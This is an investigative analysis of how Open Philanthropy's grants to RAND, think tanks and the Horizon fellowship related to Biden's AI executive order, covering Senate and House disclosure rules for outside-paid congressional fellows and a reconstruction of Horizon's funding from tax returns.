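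Politico's total of "over $15 million" and the similar $16 million in Cruz's letter count different gifts. Politico added the April and May gifts, while Cruz added the April and October gifts, the two for AI. All three gifts total $26 million, or $30 million with the higher biosecurity figure.

That is a small part of RAND's budget but a lot for it to receive from foundations. An article from around 2020, *How the RAND Corporation Became One of Philanthropy's Most Important Partners*, put RAND's income from all foundations at $21 million, less than Open Philanthropy alone gave in 2023. RAND probably also has less money that its chief executive can spend freely than money for studies that agencies have ordered. The gifts could therefore change what RAND worked on more than their share of its revenue suggests.

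### Alstott's licensing proposal

On 19 April 2023, Alstott emailed several people at the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. According to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Alstott attached a detailed plan for Congress to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems by requiring licences for them. Alstott claimed to have shared the plan with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, stressed that it was "not a RAND report", and asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet".

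RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, confirmed the email and said Alstott had wanted the document kept private because it was not final. People do ask for drafts to be kept private, but Alstott had thought this one ready to show to 40 people who might write the law, so it is fair to ask why the public couldn't see it too.

Bordelon pointed out that Open Philanthropy made its first gift of the year in the same month. The timing makes it unlikely that the gift paid for the proposal. By 19 April, Alstott had already written a detailed plan and taken it round Congress, while Matheny was using the gift to set up new programmes. This argument would be weaker if RAND had known for months that the gift was coming.

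The episode also shows a gap in RAND's disclosure policy. In a standard note to its testimony, RAND promises to disclose who paid for its published research, but says that testimony is not a research publication. Neither Matheny's testimony in June nor Alstott's in September mentions Open Philanthropy. The policy presumably doesn't cover a private memo that is "not a RAND report" or draft text for the White House either. RAND could therefore follow its policy, and a Senate aide reading Alstott's plan still wouldn't learn that a funder with strong views on AI risk was supporting RAND's work on the subject.

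### Did the money change the advice?

Hiday told Bordelon that the gifts did not affect RAND's recommendations about long-term AI dangers, and that RAND has "strict guidelines that prevent any funder from influencing our analysis or outcomes". Tessa Baker of CSET acknowledged that Open Philanthropy was its largest donor but said CSET kept "complete and independent discretion" over its projects and recommendations. She added that some CSET researchers emphasised the harms AI was already causing. Alexa Whaley of CNAS said the organisation takes no institutional positions and accepts money from many sources for purposes that fit its mission.

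Nothing in the reporting contradicts these denials that donors dictate conclusions. But the denials, like Horizon's assurances, don't settle how donors affect which subjects get studied. Whaley's answer would still allow a donor to pick a subject within CNAS's mission. CSET might have had far fewer projects to exercise its discretion over without the $97 million it had received from Open Philanthropy by 2021.

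If the gifts had changed RAND's advice, Matheny's statements from before April 2023 should differ from his later ones. In February, he told the House intelligence committee that AI and synthetic biology posed "grave security challenges for which we are currently unprepared" (RAND, 2023). On 8 March, he suggested in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023) that the government consider a regulatory framework for AI and requirements to track where AI hardware goes and what people use it for. The core of Section 4's reporting rules is already recognisable in those suggestions.

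Matheny's advice became firmer between March, when he wanted officials to "consider" requirements, and June, when he proposed compulsory reports with numerical thresholds. Although the gifts in between could raise suspicion about the funder's influence, he had good reason to offer more detail whoever was paying. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, and lawmakers spent the following months asking experts for specific proposals.

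April 2023 is a flawed starting point, however, because Matheny had already had Open Philanthropy's support by then, through its funding of CSET under him from 2019. A better comparison would use what he believed before 2019, or what similar experts without the funding were recommending in 2023. It would also help to know whether RAND ever reached a conclusion that Open Philanthropy disliked and, if so, whether the gifts continued. Cruz makes no comparison of this kind in his letter. He establishes that RAND had funders with an interest in AI policy and that the order resembled RAND's advice, then treats the connection as obvious.

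Matheny and Alstott's earlier jobs explain access to the White House more simply than money does. The *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), which he gave to the House Science Committee, records that he led White House policy on technology and national security before joining RAND. Alstott had worked in the same two White House offices, so both would have known whom to call. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Matheny had also brought Benjamin Buchanan from CSET into the White House to work on AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan, but the government reimbursed it every month, and Buchanan said he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The newspaper itself noted that donors often support people who already agree with them.

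A gift to someone who already agrees with the donor can still have a large effect, because it pays for more staff, research and meetings. The clearest example came after the order, when Open Philanthropy gave $6 million that Matheny allocated to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, which appears to be the centre Alstott directs. The evidence suggests that Matheny and Alstott would have given much the same advice on the order without the 2023 gifts. The gifts probably mattered more for how much AI work RAND could do afterwards.

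Bordelon's theory, in the interview with Schreckinger, was also closer to this than to bribery. Bordelon said that Open Philanthropy gave generously with few conditions beyond a subject to focus on, and that think tanks found this hard to refuse. Experts who thought existential risk was getting too much attention then became reluctant to say so on the record, which in Bordelon's account created an "echo chamber". This is plausible, and guidelines against interference in individual studies would do little to prevent it. It is hard to check from outside, because the main evidence comes from people who won't give their names.

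### What Congress asked, and what happened to the order

On 14 December 2023, six members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency setting up Biden's AI Safety Institute. Nextgov/FCW's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023) reported that the members worried the institute would fund poor-quality outside research. They complained that AI safety findings were often "self-referential" and had not gone through enough expert criticism.

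Politico connected the letter to RAND in *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. A committee spokeswoman said NIST had told staff on 2 November that it meant to fund two outside groups, with no apparent competition. The letter named neither group, but two anonymous sources told Politico that RAND was one of them. The lawmakers had also cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of work without academic peer review. The spokeswoman would not confirm RAND's involvement. NIST said it was exploring a competitive process and had made no decisions, but Politico wrote of "RAND's nascent partnership with NIST" as though it were settled.

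The statement that the committee was concerned about Open Philanthropy also came from the anonymous sources. The complaints the lawmakers signed were about competition, secrecy and scientific quality, and would have applied equally if RAND had received no philanthropic money.

Cruz made funding much more central. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries* (2024) describes how he asked four agencies that year for records on staff who were brought in to carry out the order but paid by outside organisations. In September he wrote to Matheny asking for a detailed account of RAND's role in the drafting, and for the names of everyone at RAND who had worked on the order or whom another organisation had paid. Those are sensible questions, and full answers would do much to settle who wrote what. But Cruz also accused the administration of using AI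 rules to censor conservatives, and wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies". Its money came mostly from Moskovitz and Tuna, not from the companies.

Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. In June 2026 he signed another AI order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that some of its tasks resemble those in Biden's, although government oversight of advanced models is now voluntary. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the new order gives officials limited access to powerful models before release and explicitly rules out licensing. Alstott's licensing plan is no closer to becoming law, but Trump still wanted the government to see the most powerful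 models early, even though he had scrapped the order RAND helped to write.

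## What must be disclosed when an outsider pays a congressional fellow?

A Horizon fellow in Congress works inside a member's or committee's office, unlike RAND's staff, who advised the White House from outside the government. Each chamber has its own rules for people paid by an outsider. The Senate's rules are stricter than Bordelon's article on the fellows suggested. Senators must publicly report who pays a fellow and how much, and on a plain reading of the Senate's guidance, a fellow can't work on subjects the funder cares about. The House doesn't require a public report.

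### The 1970 Act

According to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits such as Horizon pay fellows on Capitol Hill as well as in federal agencies. The article appears to be wrong about Capitol Hill. The Act lets federal agencies bring in staff from outside organisations. Its definition of a federal agency, published on the government's GovInfo site, covers executive agencies, the courts and a few legislative bodies such as the Library of Congress and the Botanic Garden. It does not list members' offices or congressional committees. The Office of Personnel Management can add "similar agencies", but a senator's office is not much like the bodies listed.

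The Act can therefore cover a Horizon fellow at the Commerce Department, under a written agreement between the department and the outside organisation rather than a public filing. Fellows in Congress depend on an exception to a different rule, the ban in both chambers on "unofficial office accounts", meaning private money or free labour that supports official work. Without the ban, a company could staff a senator's office. Both chambers exempt fellowships that mainly serve the fellow's own education. In the Senate, the supervising senator decides whether a fellowship qualifies, as the Senate Select Committee on Ethics explains in *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*.

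### What the Senate makes public

Rule 41, in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, applies to anyone who works in a Senate office at least eight hours a week for more than four weeks and whose pay comes from outside the federal government. The fellow's supervisor, normally the senator, must report the source and amount of the pay when the fellow starts, at the end of each quarter and when the fellow leaves. The Senate's Office of Public Records makes the reports available to anyone who asks.

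Disclosing the "source" of a fellow's pay can leave the original funder unnamed. The Senate Select Committee on Ethics' current form, the *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025), has a box for the name and address of the "sponsoring service or organization". A senator can properly fill it in with "Horizon Institute for Public Service", and the form has no box for Horizon's donors.

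Fellows who work full time for more than 90 days in a calendar year must also promise in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. The form, the Senate Select Committee on Ethics' *Agreement to Comply with the Senate Code of Official Conduct*, states the fellow's outside pay and goes to the same public office.

Anyone, including a fellow, who works in the Senate for more than 60 days at a rate of at least $151,661 a year (the 2026 figure) must also file a financial disclosure report on their own income and assets. The public can inspect these reports, but the Senate posts only those of members and candidates online. Horizon's standard 2026 stipend of $113,000 is well below the threshold. Its new senior fellows, who will receive $190,000 or more from 2027, will almost certainly have to file if they work in the Senate. They will not have to report share trades as they make them, because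 the Senate Select Committee on Ethics (2021) exempts fellows from that requirement.

### What the House leaves to its members

The House Committee on Ethics' *House Ethics Manual* (2022) contains no equivalent of the Senate's report. The sponsoring organisation should be willing to confirm its sponsorship of the fellow in writing, but nobody has to send that confirmation to a public office. To learn about the Horizon fellow at the House Science Committee in 2023, the public had to rely on Horizon's website.

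| Filing | Who provides it | Public? | What it reveals about the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate supervisor's report (Form 41.6) | The senator | Yes | The sponsor's name and the fellow's pay |
| Senate conduct agreement (Form 41.4) | The senator and the fellow | Yes | The fellow's outside pay |
| Senate financial disclosure report | Fellows above the pay threshold | Yes, on request | The fellow's own finances |
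| House confirmation of sponsorship | The sponsor, to the host office | No | The sponsor's name |

In the House, fellows should not have duties that bring any "direct or indirect benefit" to their sponsor, other than adding to the fellows' own knowledge. In one of the committee's examples, a drug company may pay a scientist to spend a year with the Science Committee if she stays away from legislation that would directly benefit the company. This rule is easy to apply to a drug company but much harder to apply to a foundation. When a Horizon fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee supported export controls on chips, a policy popular in the funder's movement, the funder did not obviously benefit in the way the drug company would. A House office could reasonably conclude that the work was allowed.

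The House can also do little to a fellow who breaks the rules. Fellows whom the House does not pay are not House employees, as the House Committee on Ethics' *House Ethics Manual* confirms, and the committee concedes that it technically cannot enforce House rules against people who are not employees. It recommends that offices get a promise of good conduct instead. (Fellows also can't carry House business cards, in case people take them for staff.)

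### A Horizon fellow in a Senate office

Suppose a fellow from the 2026 cohort started full-time work for a senator on 2 February 2026, on the standard stipend. The senator's first report was due by 9 March, a week after the fellow passed four weeks of service. More reports are due on the last day of each quarter, and a final one is due within a week of the fellow's departure. If the fellow leaves at the end of January 2027, the senator will have filed six reports, all of which can correctly name only Horizon. A constituent who reads them learns that a nonprofit pays the fellow $113,000 a year. To trace the money to Good Ventures, the constituent would have to search the foundation's tax return or Open Philanthropy's grants database.

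The Senate's conflict-of-interest check is supposed to trace funding further back than the public disclosure form does. The Senate Select Committee on Ethics' *Senate Ethics Manual* (2003) specifically addresses fellowships run by an "umbrella entity", which is a fair description of Horizon. The committee considers "every source of funds" behind the fellow's service when it looks for conflicts, so the senator's office should find out who funds Horizon and ask what those funders want from Congress. The manual requires the funders' names to be disclosed for this review, but nothing requires them to appear on the public form.

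In its current answers to common questions, the Senate Select Committee on Ethics says that a fellow whose sponsor is interested in federal tax policy on small businesses, for example, may not work on that policy. It adds that the restriction may keep some fellows out of certain offices or committees. Open Philanthropy has a declared interest in AI policy, so by the same reasoning a fellow supported by its money should not work on AI policy, even though that is why the office wanted the fellow.

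Assigning a fellow to a subject other than AI would not necessarily keep them away from the funder's interests. Senator Young's office said his fellow worked mostly on biotechnology, but Open Philanthropy is also a major funder of biosecurity.

The committee's guidance offers a possible way around this conclusion, but not a very secure one. In one passage, the committee bars a fellow from working on the funder's issues only when a single company, individual or industry "primarily" funds the fellow. Open Philanthropy's share of Horizon's recorded gifts could be anywhere from 40% to 86%, so an outsider can't tell whether the condition is met. Elsewhere the committee drops the word "primarily". In the manual's example, a professor may have to step back from some subjects because a foundation pays for her fellowship "in whole or in part".

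The stricter reading, in which "interest" includes more than a financial stake, fits the text better. The committee writes that most organisations have "identifiable legislative interests", which sounds broader than money. An office could still argue that the word means a financial stake, because a sponsor that follows small-business tax probably has members who would save money if it were cut, whereas Moskovitz and Tuna say they want no profit from AI policy.

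Even if the stricter reading is right, the senator is the first to apply it. The committee wants a case-by-case analysis and advises offices to consult it before a fellow starts, but it doesn't normally overrule a senator unless there is an actual conflict. Bordelon's article mentions neither Rule 41 nor the manual, so it presents Tim Stretton's view that fellows should avoid their funders' policy interests as a watchdog's opinion, when the Senate already gives its offices similar guidance. A reporter could have asked Heinrich, Rounds and Blumenthal whether they had consulted the committee, which would have been harder to deflect than a general question about influence.

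### How well offices follow the rules

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), where Stretton works, read all 2,014 Senate forms on file in April 2016. About 27% did not give the source of the fellow's pay, according to POGO's *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*. Stretton later put the figure at 16%, apparently because he counted only the supervisors' reports and not the conduct agreements. He told a House committee in *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs* that 14% of 442 supervisors' reports from the next two years still did not give the source.

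Some offices filed no forms. IEEE-USA, an engineers' association, listed 87 congressional fellows since 1974, a little under half of them in the Senate, and POGO found no forms for 76% of the Senate group. Some forms may be missing because the fellowships are old, since the forms POGO found go back only to 1988. But Senator Ron Wyden's office filed 82 forms between 1997 and 2000 and none from 2001 to 2011, although it had a fellow in 2009. The forms were not online, so anyone who wanted to check them had to visit the records office in person.

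Senate offices seem to have been relaxed about conflicts too. In 2015 and 2016, Sandia National Laboratories, which works on nuclear weapons, paid a fellow $124,000 to work for the Senate committee that oversees the national laboratories. Senator Maria Cantwell thanked the fellow by name for work on an energy bill that affected the laboratories. POGO could not tell whether the fellow had worked on the parts that affected the labs, and Sandia said its fellows never work on issues affecting them. If offices let an energy laboratory's employee work for that committee, it is not surprising that they let Horizon fellows work on AI.

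### AAAS, TechCongress and Eric Schmidt

The problem of funders missing from disclosure forms predates Horizon. AAAS places fellows for more than 30 scientific societies, according to a congressional memo that Travis Moore, the founder of TechCongress, attached to his *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2021). POGO found that some of these fellows named AAAS on their Senate forms, while others named the society that paid. One fellow in Senator Jon Tester's office named AAAS, although the sponsor was IEEE-USA.

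The AI fellows whom AAAS placed in 2023 raise the same problem. Technology companies supplied about 35% of the money, and a senator could complete the form by writing "AAAS". If the "primarily" test governs, the fellows could work on AI, because 35% is not most of the money. If every source counts, they have a worse problem than Horizon's fellows, because these companies sell AI products and chips and have a clear financial stake in the rules.

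TechCongress looks better on this measure because its fellowships are not tied to one technology, so a funder's interests are less likely to match a fellow's whole job. But TechCongress and AAAS, the two programmes Zwetsloot and Levine had cited in Horizon's defence, have both taken money from Horizon. Impala, a website that profiles grantmakers, lists grants from Horizon of about $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS. Both are separate organisations from Horizon, and AAAS was placing fellows decades before Horizon existed.

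Suresh Venkatasubramanian preferred to compare Open Philanthropy with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and told Bordelon that it was following "the same playbook" of paying to place people around Washington. The best-known posts that Schmidt's money supported were in the White House science office. Politico reported in 2022 that his philanthropy had indirectly paid the salaries of two people there. Congress's rules don't apply to the White House, but the method is similar in both cases, with a rich donor paying an intermediary whose name is the one people see.

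### Proposals for fuller disclosure

Campaigners were asking for more disclosure well before anyone reported on Horizon. In November 2016 six groups, including the National Taxpayers Union, urged the House to make fellows disclose who pays them and how much. Their letter, in POGO's *Congress* (2016), notes that House members and staff already have to disclose trips that outsiders pay for. Those disclosures are public, but there is no equivalent record for a fellow's sponsored year.

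Stretton wanted the House to copy the Senate's forms and both chambers to put them online. That would be a clear improvement, but on its own it would still allow "Horizon" as a complete answer. Moore's proposal of a public register of outside-paid fellows is better suited to the problem. The register would give the original source of the money, any organisation it passed through, the amount and the fellow's office. It would list Good Ventures beside Horizon for a Horizon fellow, and might have to list three organisations for a TechCongress fellow on Horizon's money. To his credit, Moore proposed this while running a fellowship that would have to comply.

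Donor-advised funds would still make disclosure difficult. If Horizon knows only that a gift came from the National Philanthropic Trust, it can't name the person who recommended the gift. Congress would have to decide whether a fellowship could use such money.

Neither chamber adopted Moore's idea in its later documents. The House's 2022 manual added no public report, and the Senate's January 2025 form still has space only for the sponsor. The Senate's 2026 guidance updates the pay thresholds and keeps the ban on working on a sponsor's issues.

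### Recusal and the shortage of experts

Moore's case for fellowships starts from his time as a congressional aide. In 2013 he had to advise Representative Henry Waxman on a cybersecurity bill and needed someone to explain what it meant to anonymise personal data. He could find nobody in Congress who knew, so he asked a technology company's lobbyist. By 2021 he estimated that fewer than 20 of Congress's nearly 3,500 legislative staff had a technical background. He runs a fellowship and so has a reason to stress the shortage, but even if the true number were several times higher, technical staff would still be a small minority. Many technologists were willing to work in Congress, since 865 had applied to TechCongress in the previous year.

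This is a good argument against strict recusal. If an AI specialist is barred from working on AI, the office may well turn to a lobbyist, who usually has a stronger interest in the answer than a foundation does. The argument doesn't apply to disclosure, because naming Good Ventures on a form would not deprive Congress of any experts.

Stretton answers that fellowships exist to educate the fellow, not to provide "free labor for congressional offices", and that Congress should pay for the experts it needs. The rules support his view, since a fellowship is exempt from the ban on private support only if it is mainly educational. The more an office depends on its fellow to do a missing staffer's work, the weaker the legal case for having the fellow. Horizon's supporters therefore can't easily defend its fellowships by citing both the educational exemption and the shortage of staff.

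POGO tried the strict approach when it ran a congressional fellowship in 2018 and 2019. It published each fellow's stipend and host office, made fellows agree not to work on anything that would benefit POGO, and limited its contact with them to matters such as pay. Stretton reported that these rules caused no undue burden. A programme that recruits people specifically for AI, with money from a funder that cares about AI, could quite easily publish the same details and limit contact, but it would have to give up most of its purpose to adopt POGO's restriction on what fellows work on.

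Paying fellows with public money avoids reliance on a private donor but can still create a conflict of interest. Congress authorised a fellowship in the 2020 defence bill that places scientists and engineers in congressional offices at the Pentagon's expense, and Moore wanted to expand it and have other departments set up their own. The fellows would then work for the people who oversee the department that pays them. The Senate Select Committee on Ethics is more lenient with fellows on a government salary because it considers them to be in public service already. A naval officer, for example, may work on matters of general interest to the Navy, but not on anything that would particularly benefit the officer's own position. Congress could avoid both private funding and conflicts with the departments it oversees by hiring the specialists itself.

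## Which facts were public before the articles appeared?

Senate forms may list only Horizon, so finding out who ultimately pays its fellows means searching websites and tax returns. These sources already contained a good deal of information in October 2023. Bordelon could find the cost of the first class of fellows on Open Philanthropy's website and one Senate fellow's previous job at OpenAI on Horizon's website. More recent sums were harder to find, and neither organisation supplied them when Bordelon asked.

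### Where the reported facts came from

The table traces the main facts in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* and in Politico's December reporting on RAND.

| Fact | Source | Public before the article? |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly $3 million for the first class of fellows | Open Philanthropy's grant page | Yes |
| Fellows in Senate offices, committees, agencies and think tanks | Horizon's list of fellows, the grant page, other documents, interviews | Mostly |
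| Blumenthal's fellow came from OpenAI | The fellow's biography on Horizon's website | Yes |
| Fellows would help draft legislation | Open Philanthropy's call for applicants | Yes |
| Two or more fellows attended the closed Senate forum | Photographs taken inside | Unclear |
| The fellowship would consider people interested in catastrophic risks | Open Philanthropy's Google document, August 2022 | Unclear; the wording was not on Horizon's page |
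| Grants to RAND, CSET and CNAS | Probably the grants database | Mostly |
| Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic | No source given, but Anthropic had announced it in 2021 | Yes |
| Alstott's licensing proposal | A private email | No |
| RAND's drafts for Biden's order and its staff's worries about the funder | A recording of an internal meeting and other reporting | No |
| Spending on Horizon fellows since the first grant | Levine would not say | No |
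| Open Philanthropy's share of Horizon's funding | Zwetsloot did not answer | Partly, in Horizon's tax return |
| Whether Blumenthal's fellow worked on licensing | Blumenthal's office would not say | No |

The first class of fellows is the best documented. According to Open Philanthropy's grant page, dated January 2022, the $2,869,940 covered grants to fellows, grants to some of their hosts and the cost of running the programme. The page lists 15 fellows and their hosts. Ten fellows went to think tanks and other research centres, three to federal departments, one to Heinrich's office and one to a Senate Commerce subcommittee. A 2025 copy of the page has all these names, but Open Philanthropy may have added them after it posted the grant.

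Bordelon cited Horizon's website, along with documents and interviews, for later fellows. The leaked material was about RAND. Nothing in the article about the fellows clearly depended on a leak, though the photographs from the forum, which was closed to the press, may have.

The August 2022 recruitment document is harder to classify, because it was a Google document and Bordelon does not explain whether Open Philanthropy had linked to it from a public page. Horizon may have left the language about catastrophic risks off its own page because it looked bad, or, as a new organisation, it may have written its page from scratch. Bordelon's wording leaves open whether Horizon also dropped the document's promise of "ideological diversity". If it did, the first explanation is less convincing, because that promise would have helped its image. Either way, leaving out the catastrophic risks concealed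 little, since Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for applicants had similar language about them.

OpenAI declined to comment on its ties to Open Philanthropy, Anthropic declined to comment on the record, and Asana did not reply. But Levine and Zwetsloot could have supplied the two most useful missing facts, which were both about money.

### "Covertly" and "kind of hidden"

In a *Fortune* newsletter, Lazzaro used the word "covertly" and described the fellowship as part of an effort to sway officials "quietly from the inside". Lazzaro cited Politico's article as evidence, but it does not support the word "covertly". Open Philanthropy had put its own name on the fellowship, published its cost and advertised what the fellows would do. Alstott's request to keep a proposal off the public internet would have been better evidence of secrecy, but Lazzaro did not mention it, and Alstott worked for RAND,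 not Open Philanthropy.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian's remark that "it's all kind of hidden" is easier to defend. In Bordelon's article, it follows the worry that Open Philanthropy could push Congress towards policies without lawmakers knowing about the conflicts of interest, and a lawmaker can be unaware of a grant that has been on a website for over a year.

A Senate aide who met a Horizon fellow in October 2023 and searched the grants database for "Horizon" would probably not have found the page for the $2.87 million grant. Even the 2025 copy of the page uses the fellowship's old name and does not mention Horizon. The aide would have needed to know the old name to find the page, and would have learned only about the first class from it.

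Bordelon knew the history but could not get the later figures. So anyone prepared to dig a little could find out who the funder was, but not how much support it gave. "Kind of hidden" is a fair description, though it would not have been if Levine or Zwetsloot had given Bordelon a number.

### Horizon's income from 2022 to 2024

The share that Zwetsloot did not state was almost public already. On 12 September 2023, a month before the article, Horizon filed its tax return for 2022. The public copy, which Civic Intelligence reproduces, shows income of $11,937,990 but omits the donors' names. Readers can still work out from another part of the return that a single donor gave nearly all the money.

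A new charity has to calculate how much of its support comes from large donors by adding up what each donor gave above a limit of 2% of its total support. For Horizon, the limit was $238,760 and the sum was $11,599,230. If two donors had passed the limit, they would have given that sum plus twice the limit, or about $12.08 million, which is more than Horizon's whole income. So only one donor passed it, and that donor gave $11,599,230 plus $238,760, or $11,837,990.

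Good Ventures' *Return of Private Foundation* lists a grant of $11,837,990 to Horizon. The remaining $100,000 of Horizon's 2022 income matches a gift that Grantable records from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, one of the usual payers of Open Philanthropy's grants. All of Horizon's income that year therefore came from Open Philanthropy's funding bodies.

The two returns also correct the date of the large grant. Grantable puts it in 2023, but Good Ventures' tax year ran from July 2022 to June 2023, and Horizon already had $11.8 million in cash at the end of December 2022. The money must therefore have arrived in the second half of 2022, well before Bordelon asked about it. Contributions in 2023 were another $3,930,916, according to Cause IQ. Even if none of that came on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, Open Philanthropy's share of everything donors had given Horizon by the end of 2023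 was at least 75%, compared with a little under two-thirds when calculated from Grantable's dates.

A reporter could have asked Horizon for the return, since Horizon had ticked the box for supplying copies on request. The return would not have named Good Ventures, but a reporter who already knew that Open Philanthropy had launched Horizon could have guessed the name. The return also lists Horizon's three board members, including Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board at the time. Bordelon listed several links between Open Philanthropy and OpenAI but not this one, which suggests that the article did not draw on the return.

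For the years after 2022, the records get much worse:

| Year | Horizon's income on its own returns | Gifts on payers' returns | Part paid through donor-advised funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $11,937,990 | $11,937,990 | None |
| 2023 | $4,351,283 | $140,000 | $5,000 |
| 2024 | $13,091,933 | $11,545,576 | $11,225,835 |
| Uncertain | | $6,451,344 | $6,451,344 |
| Total | $29,381,206 | $30,074,910 | $17,682,179 |

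The Good Ventures figure matches Grantable's compilation of the payers' tax returns to the dollar. The $30.1 million total can't be quite right for these three years, because it exceeds Horizon's total income by about $700,000, and that income includes more than $400,000 of investment earnings from 2023 alone.

The $6,451,344 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation is the doubtful item. Grantable dates it to 2022, but Good Ventures and the Action Fund account for all of Horizon's income that year. The whole sum would not fit within Horizon's contributions for 2023 either. The community foundation may have recorded a promise in 2022 and paid it over several years, or the date may be wrong. Cause IQ lists the same gift, but this adds little confirmation because it probably takes the figure from the same return. The National Philanthropic Trust's $7.5 million does fit within Horizon's income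 for 2024.

In 2022, anyone with both tax returns could trace all of Horizon's money to Open Philanthropy. In 2024, about 97% of the gifts to Horizon listed on the payers' returns came through donor-advised funds, whose sponsors do not name the original donors. Giving What We Can, a group that encourages effective giving, was one of the few payers to describe what Horizon does. It passed on $104,741 to help AI and biotechnology experts move into policy.

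Such gifts help a charity pass the public-support test, although receiving them so soon after critical press coverage looks suspicious. Only $338,760 of Horizon's support in 2022, or 2.8%, counted as coming from the public. A charity usually needs a third, although new ones have five years to reach that share. Horizon would therefore have needed money of this kind whether or not Politico had written about it, but the public now knows less about its donors than it did for 2022.

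### What the grants database leaves out

At the time of the articles, Open Philanthropy promised to publish "almost all" of its grants. Its *Our process for publishing grant pages* lists exceptions that include safety, privacy and what it calls impact. The safety exception covers, for example, grantees in countries whose governments target people who run charitable projects. The impact exception covers cases such as grantees who work on contentious political issues, where publication could help their opponents prepare.

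The impact exception could easily apply to AI policy work in Washington. There is no evidence that Open Philanthropy used it for Horizon or the think tanks, and it published most of its known grants to them. But a critic who suspects that the list omits politically sensitive grants can point out that the policy allows such omissions. Open Philanthropy also published only some of its contracts for "grant-like" work, such as research on a priority topic.

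An unpublished grant paid by Good Ventures will still appear on the foundation's tax return, but this can take a long time. Good Ventures filed its return for the year to June 2023 in May 2024, so a grant paid on 1 July 2022 took more than 22 months to appear there. Cause IQ picked up the Horizon grant on 10 August 2024, ten months after Bordelon's article. An unpublished grant made through a donor-advised fund may never be traceable to Open Philanthropy.

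Grants can also appear in public databases with dates later than the payments. Open Philanthropy dates its $10.5 million gift to RAND to October 2023, but Good Ventures' return lists a payment to RAND of exactly that size among those it made by 30 June. The return also lists a further payment to RAND of $666,667. If the $10.5 million payment is the same gift, RAND had the money at least three months before the date in the database, and Bordelon's October total of more than $15 million should have been about $26 million. Whatever the reason for the later date, a reporter who relied on the published grants would therefore have understated the funder's support for RAND by about 40%.

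The return also contains details that the database lacks. In the year to June 2023, Good Ventures paid 11 of the first 15 fellows directly, a total of $927,083, including $59,025 to the fellow whom Open Philanthropy lists in Heinrich's office and $85,538 to the one on the Senate Commerce subcommittee. Later fellows were paid from Horizon's pooled funds, but these two payments can be traced from the foundation to a fellow in the Senate. The two fellows' Senate forms, which would have been public in 2023, should presumably have named Good Ventures or Open Philanthropy as the source of their pay.

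Readers need both documents to match the payments to the offices. The tax return lists the fellows by name and gives the foundation's own address, while the grant page lists the fellows' hosts. Such matching may become harder for other programmes, because in 2023 Open Philanthropy stopped naming most individual recipients and removed some names from older pages. The change protects the privacy of students and junior researchers, who make up most of the individuals on the return. But it also means the public can now learn more about who got the money from a late, hard-to-read tax form than from the funder's own website.

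### Donors whom Open Philanthropy advises

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance and policy, published an online post in November 2024 to correct misconceptions. He wrote that Open Philanthropy regularly advised more than 20 philanthropists besides Good Ventures. In the previous year, it had helped move tens of millions of dollars from such donors to organisations working on catastrophic risks, including some that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding.

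Muehlhauser stressed that these donors were independent and declined most of the recommendations. Their grants are therefore not really Open Philanthropy's, and its publication policy, which covers "our grants", does not commit it to listing them. But Open Philanthropy may have found and investigated a recipient and persuaded the donor to fund it. Readers trying to gauge its influence would want such grants listed, even if donors preferred privacy.

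One of his reasons for using other donors is directly relevant to Politico's reporting. He wrote that some organisations may prefer funders without Open Philanthropy's past or present connections to particular grantees and AI companies. A think tank that wants to be independent has a good reason to diversify its funding in this way. But if Open Philanthropy helped it get the money, its list of funders would make it look less connected to the network than it is.

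The amount of money involved was disputed. A critic within effective altruism replied that Good Ventures still supplied at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, and offered to bet on it. The critic argued that Open Philanthropy should not get full credit for a grant that another donor might have made anyway, but conceded that Good Ventures' share could be substantially lower in AI policy. Muehlhauser answered that 95% was wrong, including for his own team. He gave no figure for the team, so the gap in the public record may well be largest for the grants that journalists were writing about. In the organisation's own totals for 2025, across all causes, other donors' share was closer to 20% than 5%.

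### Searching the grants for political bias

Around the same time, effective altruists online were using the database to test a critic's claim that Open Philanthropy would not fund any policy work "even slightly right of center". Someone offered a counterexample: Open Philanthropy had supported a Norwegian think tank that discussed foreign aid with conservative lawmakers. The critic replied that the claim was about American politics.

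The critic then gave the spreadsheet of grants since January 2024 to o1-preview, an OpenAI model of the time, and asked whether any had gone to a right-of-centre political organisation in the United States. The model found none. Another user suggested asking the same question about the left, and the model identified 11 of 151 grants, worth $6.4 million, or about 4% of the money.

The 11 grants do not make a strong case for bias. They included two to groups that want cities to allow more housing, a cause with supporters in both parties, and two to the Clinton Health Access Initiative for global health work. The largest, $2.5 million, went to a trade association for plant-based food. One user objected that the model had classed animal welfare and global health as left-wing causes. The critic was also unimpressed with the answer, and thought that some of the AI grants, none of which the model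 had picked out, leaned left.

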